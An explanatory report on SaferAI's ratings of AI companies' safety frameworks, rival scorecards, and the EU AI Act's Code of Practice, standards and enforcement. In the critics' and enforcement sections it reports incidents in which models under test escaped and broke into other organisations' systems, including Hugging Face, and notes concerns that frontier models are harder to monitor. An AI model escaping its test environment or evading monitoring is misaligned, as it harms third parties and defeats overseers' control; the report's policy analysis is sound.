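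The ratings can also understate a company's safety work. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but gets no credit for it because the practice isn't in its framework. Google DeepMind told TIME that the July 2025 ratings did not take all of its safety work into account.

Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate careful companies that publish little and overrate companies that promise a lot. They also concede that they check whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a company can score well with a capability threshold that is far too high to identify a dangerous model. They argue that a framework is supposed to tell outsiders what a company will do, while research papers don't commit it to anything. That is a fair defence as long as nobody treats the score as a measure of a company's safety.

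Companies can also benefit from silence under this method. Mistral was one of six companies that had promised a framework at Seoul and had not published one, so the study doesn't rate it, whereas xAI, which said almost nothing in 2024, got a zero. Precise promises also carry legal risk, since California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when companies break their published commitments. A cautious lawyer would make the wording vaguer, which would lower the company's score. The study responds that this exposure is the kind of accountability that frameworks are meant to provide.

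### SaferAI's own yardstick

SaferAI rates companies against a framework that its own staff developed, so a company with a different but sound approach could score badly. For example, a company that planned for a fixed list of severe accidents, as nuclear regulators require, could earn credit for a qualitative risk tolerance but not for the criteria that require probabilities.

The authors describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark and expect low scores because the field is so young. They allow some alternatives. For example, a company without thorough internal evaluations can still get full marks on some criteria by having outsiders do them. The authors acknowledge that effective AI risk management may need approaches nobody has invented yet.

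The G42 rating is more awkward because SaferAI helped to write the framework it was rating. It ranked G42 third out of twelve, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's help in two footnotes, but their account of the scoring process describes no special arrangement for G42, such as having outsiders score it. When SaferAI launched the ratings, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio endorsed them, saying "We can't let them grade their own homework." SaferAI's rating of G42 is open to a similar objection.

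The detailed scores show no obvious favouritism. G42 received 0% for board oversight and for consulting anyone about its risk tolerance, and 2% for measures against loss of control. Its high rank comes from governance, where it was the only company with a dedicated risk committee of managers. On the other three dimensions it averages just under 20%, behind Meta and Google DeepMind at about 23%. But the conflict of interest could raise a client's score even if the marking is honest, because an adviser who knows the criteria can help the client write a framework that fits them. SaferAI could address this fairly cheaply by listing its clients separately or paying outsiders to score them.

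### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI released the second editions of their ratings on the same day in July 2025. The institute's index covered more areas, including companies' handling of current harms, their governance, their openness and their plans for controlling superhuman AI. Six independent experts set the grades, using policies, research papers, news reports and information that companies supplied privately. Overall, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and both Meta and xAI a D. No company got better than a D for its plans to control superhuman AI.

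The two organisations agreed on the top two companies and found standards generally poor, but they disagreed about Meta, which SaferAI placed slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. The study attributes the difference to Meta's more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind often writes that it "may" do something. The other raters also gave credit for published research and reports on models. A buyer can use SaferAI's scores to see what a company has committed to do. The institute's index is a better guide to what a company has actually done, although its experts still depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal.

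The Future of Life Institute kept its independent review panel for the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026). This separates the people who design the index from those who give the grades, which SaferAI doesn't do. The two organisations are connected through Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute and whom Chow names as one of SaferAI's two main funders. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, which ranks first in both ratings. There is no sign that these ties helped Anthropic, whose conduct Campos openly criticised.

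### Do ratings change what companies do?

The best evidence that the ratings influence companies comes from the months after the first edition, but it is weak. Campos had said he hoped xAI would publish something within six months, and it published a draft framework in February 2025. Meta published a framework that month too, and both companies' scores rose. But both had promised at Seoul to publish by that month's Paris summit, so they would probably have published without the ratings.

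After the second edition, xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their safety frameworks. In August 2025 xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In September Google DeepMind stopped naming the internal councils that review its safety decisions. It also removed some numerical thresholds and allowed itself to justify releasing a model by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. xAI's overall score fell from 18% in the July ratings to 16% in the study, while Google DeepMind's stayed at 20%.

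In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally, though it explained its reasoning at length. The study's 34% score is for the previous version of Anthropic's policy. Losing all its credit for pausing would lower that score by only 1.6 points, so concern for its rating would have given a company little reason to keep the commitment.

The ratings may still have an effect, since companies might have weakened their frameworks further without them. A better test would compare how fast companies improve on the criteria SaferAI scores and on similar practices it doesn't, or check whether they cite the ratings when they explain a change. No one seems to have made such a comparison. For now, the ratings are more useful as a record. Stelling and colleagues scored successive versions of the frameworks against the same criteria, so they could show which promises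 xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened, although neither company had clearly explained the changes.

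## The EU Code of Practice, technical standards and enforcement

The 2025 framework needs someone outside the company who can check its risk estimates and make it stop. For companies that sell in the EU, the AI Office now does part of that job under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products.

### What the Act requires

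Article 53 requires every provider of a GPAI model to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) calls these duties the baseline. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable GPAI models could cause. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to break their safeguards, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

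By default, Article 55 applies to a model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) and each token (a word or part of one) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text is just over the line:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^25

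The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a provider above it can argue that its model poses none. CCIA, a lobby group for large technology companies, called the threshold outdated in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). According to Campos, the experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice had suggested 10^26, which would leave the AI Office far fewer models to supervise. That would help a small office, but developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing, so a dangerous model could fall below a higher threshold.

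A provider can show that it complies by following the voluntary Code or in some other way. The Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Papadatos therefore overstated the Code's legal effect in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), where he wrote that following it gives a company a "presumption of conformity" with Articles 53 and 55. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission may also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

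### From the first draft to the final text

Independent experts published the first draft in November 2024, a second in December and a third in March 2025. Participants could comment on the third until 30 March, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final text came out on 10 July. Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the work on Safety and Security, the chapter on systemic risk. More than a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups gave feedback, and Campos counted over ten workshops with the developers.

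Touzet's own published view of the Code is one sentence praising the first drafts, in the RUSI commentary she wrote with Campos. Among her colleagues, Papadatos called the final version "a massive step in the right direction", and Campos considered it a major success.

They most liked that companies could no longer choose which dangers to cover. The Code names four that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Papadatos noted that Anthropic's policy at the time did not cover manipulation and that Meta's left out loss of control. Signatories must also write risk models and estimate the probability and severity of harm. As an example of the estimates he hoped for, Campos gave a 1% to 10% chance that someone misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people. He thought some companies already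 made such estimates but kept them private for fear of bad publicity.

Campos also liked a small provision that requires companies to give the AI Office a few random examples of what a model did in each test. The examples reveal a badly run test without exposing all of it. When an audience member asked how anyone would know the sample was random, Campos conceded that nobody could watch the company choose it.

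His main regret was that the last draft left out whistleblower protection, which had been in three earlier drafts. He guessed that this was probably because a large company objected. He also expected the public to see only summaries of the reports that go to the AI Office.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

### The Code and the 2025 framework compared

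Measure 4.1 of the Safety and Security chapter covers how a company decides which risks are acceptable. For each systemic risk, the company normally defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, explains how it will use them to judge the risk, and leaves a safety margin for mistakes in its tests. A tier works much like the framework's KRI threshold, but a company derives that threshold from its risk tolerance, while under the Code it can set a tier without saying what probability it would accept and can put its risk estimates in words.

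Two companies could therefore comply equally well while accepting very different levels of risk, which Papadatos lists among the Code's gaps. He wants future rules to set explicit limits, as aviation regulators do, but acknowledges that this is hard while AI risk management is so new.

Under Measure 4.2, a company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model, and then assess the risks again. Campos read this as ruling out a provision in Anthropic's policy that let the company cross a threshold with temporary safeguards when the permanent ones weren't ready.

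This is close to the framework's rule for stopping, but the framework also requires a company to set in advance how well its safeguards must work, as a KCI threshold. The Code has an equivalent for theft, since companies must state which attackers their security will keep out, including criminals and disloyal employees. Campos compared this to "security level 3", the level in the framework's fictional example. For misuse by paying customers, the Code sets no such target, so a company keen to release a model has more room to decide that its filters are good enough.

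Measure 8.1 matches the framework most closely. It divides responsibilities among managers, a risk committee and independent auditors, much as the framework does. Campos said this part surprised him most, because it was the biggest change from what AI companies were doing.

SaferAI had ways to influence the Code, but it is unclear whether it did. Papadatos sent comments during the public consultation. Bengio had endorsed SaferAI's company ratings in October 2024, so at least one of the chairs knew its work. But the first draft appeared three months before the framework paper, and Campos himself traced the Code's basic steps to practices that chemical, aviation and nuclear companies had developed separately. The Code also drew on the AI companies' own policies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which Campos co-wrote,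 compares the third draft with what leading developers had already promised or done.

A common source explains most of the similarity. SaferAI may still have changed particular passages, and comparing its dated comments with the changes between drafts could test this. Campos made a more modest claim, that the Code had "largely improved upon" SaferAI's framework.

### The critics' case

Hugging Face objected that the drafts gave too much weight to speculative risks and would burden small developers. A firm with ten engineers has no compliance department, and working on a catastrophe that nobody has observed leaves it less time for harms that people already report. Developers who release their models openly also can't monitor or switch off copies that other people run.

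The complaint about speculation is weaker for loss of control now that OpenAI's escaped models have hacked Hugging Face itself. The complaint about burdens is stronger, though the training threshold spares most small developers. Campos pointed to a rule that also limits the burden: a company that has shown its most capable model to be safe has little extra to do for smaller models with similar safeguards. This helps Anthropic, which has models of several sizes, more than it helps a start-up with a single large one.

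Human rights advocates had the opposite worry, because the third draft moved risks such as large-scale discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one, even though the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. The final text requires companies to consider rights when they look for further risks, but lets them decide whether those risks are systemic. One defence of this approach is that discrimination doesn't require an especially capable model, while the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that only the most advanced models have.

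Papadatos and Campos praised the four compulsory risks without addressing this objection. But SaferAI's own framework gives the advocates some support, because large-scale discrimination would hardly meet its conditions for excluding a known risk.

techUK's *EU releases final version of AI Code of Practice* records industry's complaint that the Code went beyond the law. For example, the Act mentions independent outside testing as one possibility, whereas the Code normally requires it, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. Companies could fairly say that a voluntary text becomes partly compulsory once it is the easiest way to satisfy the regulator, and that no parliament voted on its details. Papadatos answers that outside testing stops companies from marking their own work. That is a good reason for the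 rule, but it doesn't settle who had the authority to make it.

According to Papadatos, the heads of 46 companies also asked for a two-year pause in the GPAI rules. They didn't get it.

### Technical standards

A harmonised standard would give companies the legal certainty that the Code can't. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, draft AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. The Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman that once it has reviewed a standard and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the law. ISO and IEC write international AI standards in a committee called SC 42. Companies can use these standards anywhere, but following them alone doesn't create that presumption.

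According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European standards now in preparation are for high-risk AI systems, such as software for sorting job applications or scoring exams. They don't cover GPAI models, which are a separate category. The draft most relevant to SaferAI is on risk management. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* describes it as covering risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not the risks that organisations themselves face. A provider must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft, like the Code, doesn't say how much risk is acceptable.

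James Gealy, SaferAI's head of standardisation, works on this standard and supports both committees, according to his OECD.AI profile. He previously spent fifteen years in the space industry. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that people from SaferAI attended JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen as members of national delegations, while consumer groups and trade unions had their own representatives. SaferAI's influence there is difficult to measure because about 200 participants from 22 European countries had registered and drafts don't show who proposed which sentence.

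Pouget, Holtman and Emborg said in *Standard Setting* (2023, last updated June 2025) that drafting of the standards was behind schedule. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft that did well in its public enquiry could skip the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This saves months but means publishing standards with known faults.

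The EU then postponed key rules that the standards support. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because member states were slow to implement the Act and companies wanted more time. According to Uuk, the duty to assess how high-risk systems affect people's rights now starts on 2 December 2027. This gives the committee longer to finish the standards, which the Commission's FAQ describes as still under development. The same package of changes also added a ban on apps that create fake nude images, according to the European Commission's page *AI Act*. Touzet and SaferAI do not appear to have taken a public position on the package.

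### Enforcement since August 2026

The GPAI rules kept their timetable, applying to new models from August 2025 and becoming enforceable by the AI Office on 2 August 2026. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) sets out the office's three main powers. The office can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate a model itself under Article 92, and request corrective measures under Article 93. In the most serious cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

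In 2025, Papadatos doubted that such fines would deter companies that spend far more than they earn. A developer with €10 billion in sales and €20 billion in costs would pay at most €300 million, or 1.5% of its costs. Losing access to the European market would hurt more. He expected the Code's success to depend mainly on the political will and money the Commission put into enforcement.

He had reason to worry about funding, at least. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, said enforcement was not at the level he wanted.

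The AI Office did start quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also set up a reporting tool for whistleblowers, which partly fills the gap that Campos regretted but does not itself protect them from being fired.

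Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that models under test had got into other organisations' systems. A Commission spokesman said it was "high time" the providers got their house in order (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

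In November the Commission followed up by asking the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

### Does the Act reach a model that is still being tested?

The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers must manage systemic risk from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. It also acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an earlier incident, in May. That acknowledgement makes sense only if the reporting duty can cover testing.

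Several lawyers disagree, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. He said there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

The exemption has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. This exception does not seem to cover a model that breaks out of a closed test and enters someone else's network, because the model is then in the real world but not being tested for its intended purpose.

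Much may depend on which model was involved. According to Stan, one of the two models that hacked Hugging Face was OpenAI's flagship. If a company already sells a model in Europe, it is hard to argue that its duty to manage the model's risks lapses while its engineers test it. The argument is much stronger for a prototype that nobody outside the company can use. Cornelißen reports that the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU.

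Papadatos had pointed to this weakness in an AI Frontiers article a year before the incidents. He wrote that the Act covers only models on the EU market, which leaves out models a company uses solely for its own AI research, and he called this gap crucial for loss of control. He reads the Act more narrowly than the Commission does. If he is right, the Code's rules on acceptable risk do not bind a company during the period when an escape may be most likely. Under the 2025 framework, by contrast, companies would monitor their models throughout training.

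Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, its strongest powers are poorly suited to the problem. A recall removes a product from European customers but doesn't affect a test in California. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider could also say it had fixed the fault or switched to another model. He suggested that regulators specify which safeguards they might demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until its provider has dealt with the safety problems.

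The other difficulty is information. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office still depends on the companies' own definitions of a safe model and a conclusive test, and proposes a public taxonomy to make those choices visible. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil society groups urge the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare about their computing use and test results. They also call on the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

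Touzet does not appear to have published anything on enforcement. In August 2025, a year before enforcement began, Campos expected the Code to improve practices more at the better companies than at the worst, which he thought would do as little as they could get away with. He doubted that the EU could stop them on its own.
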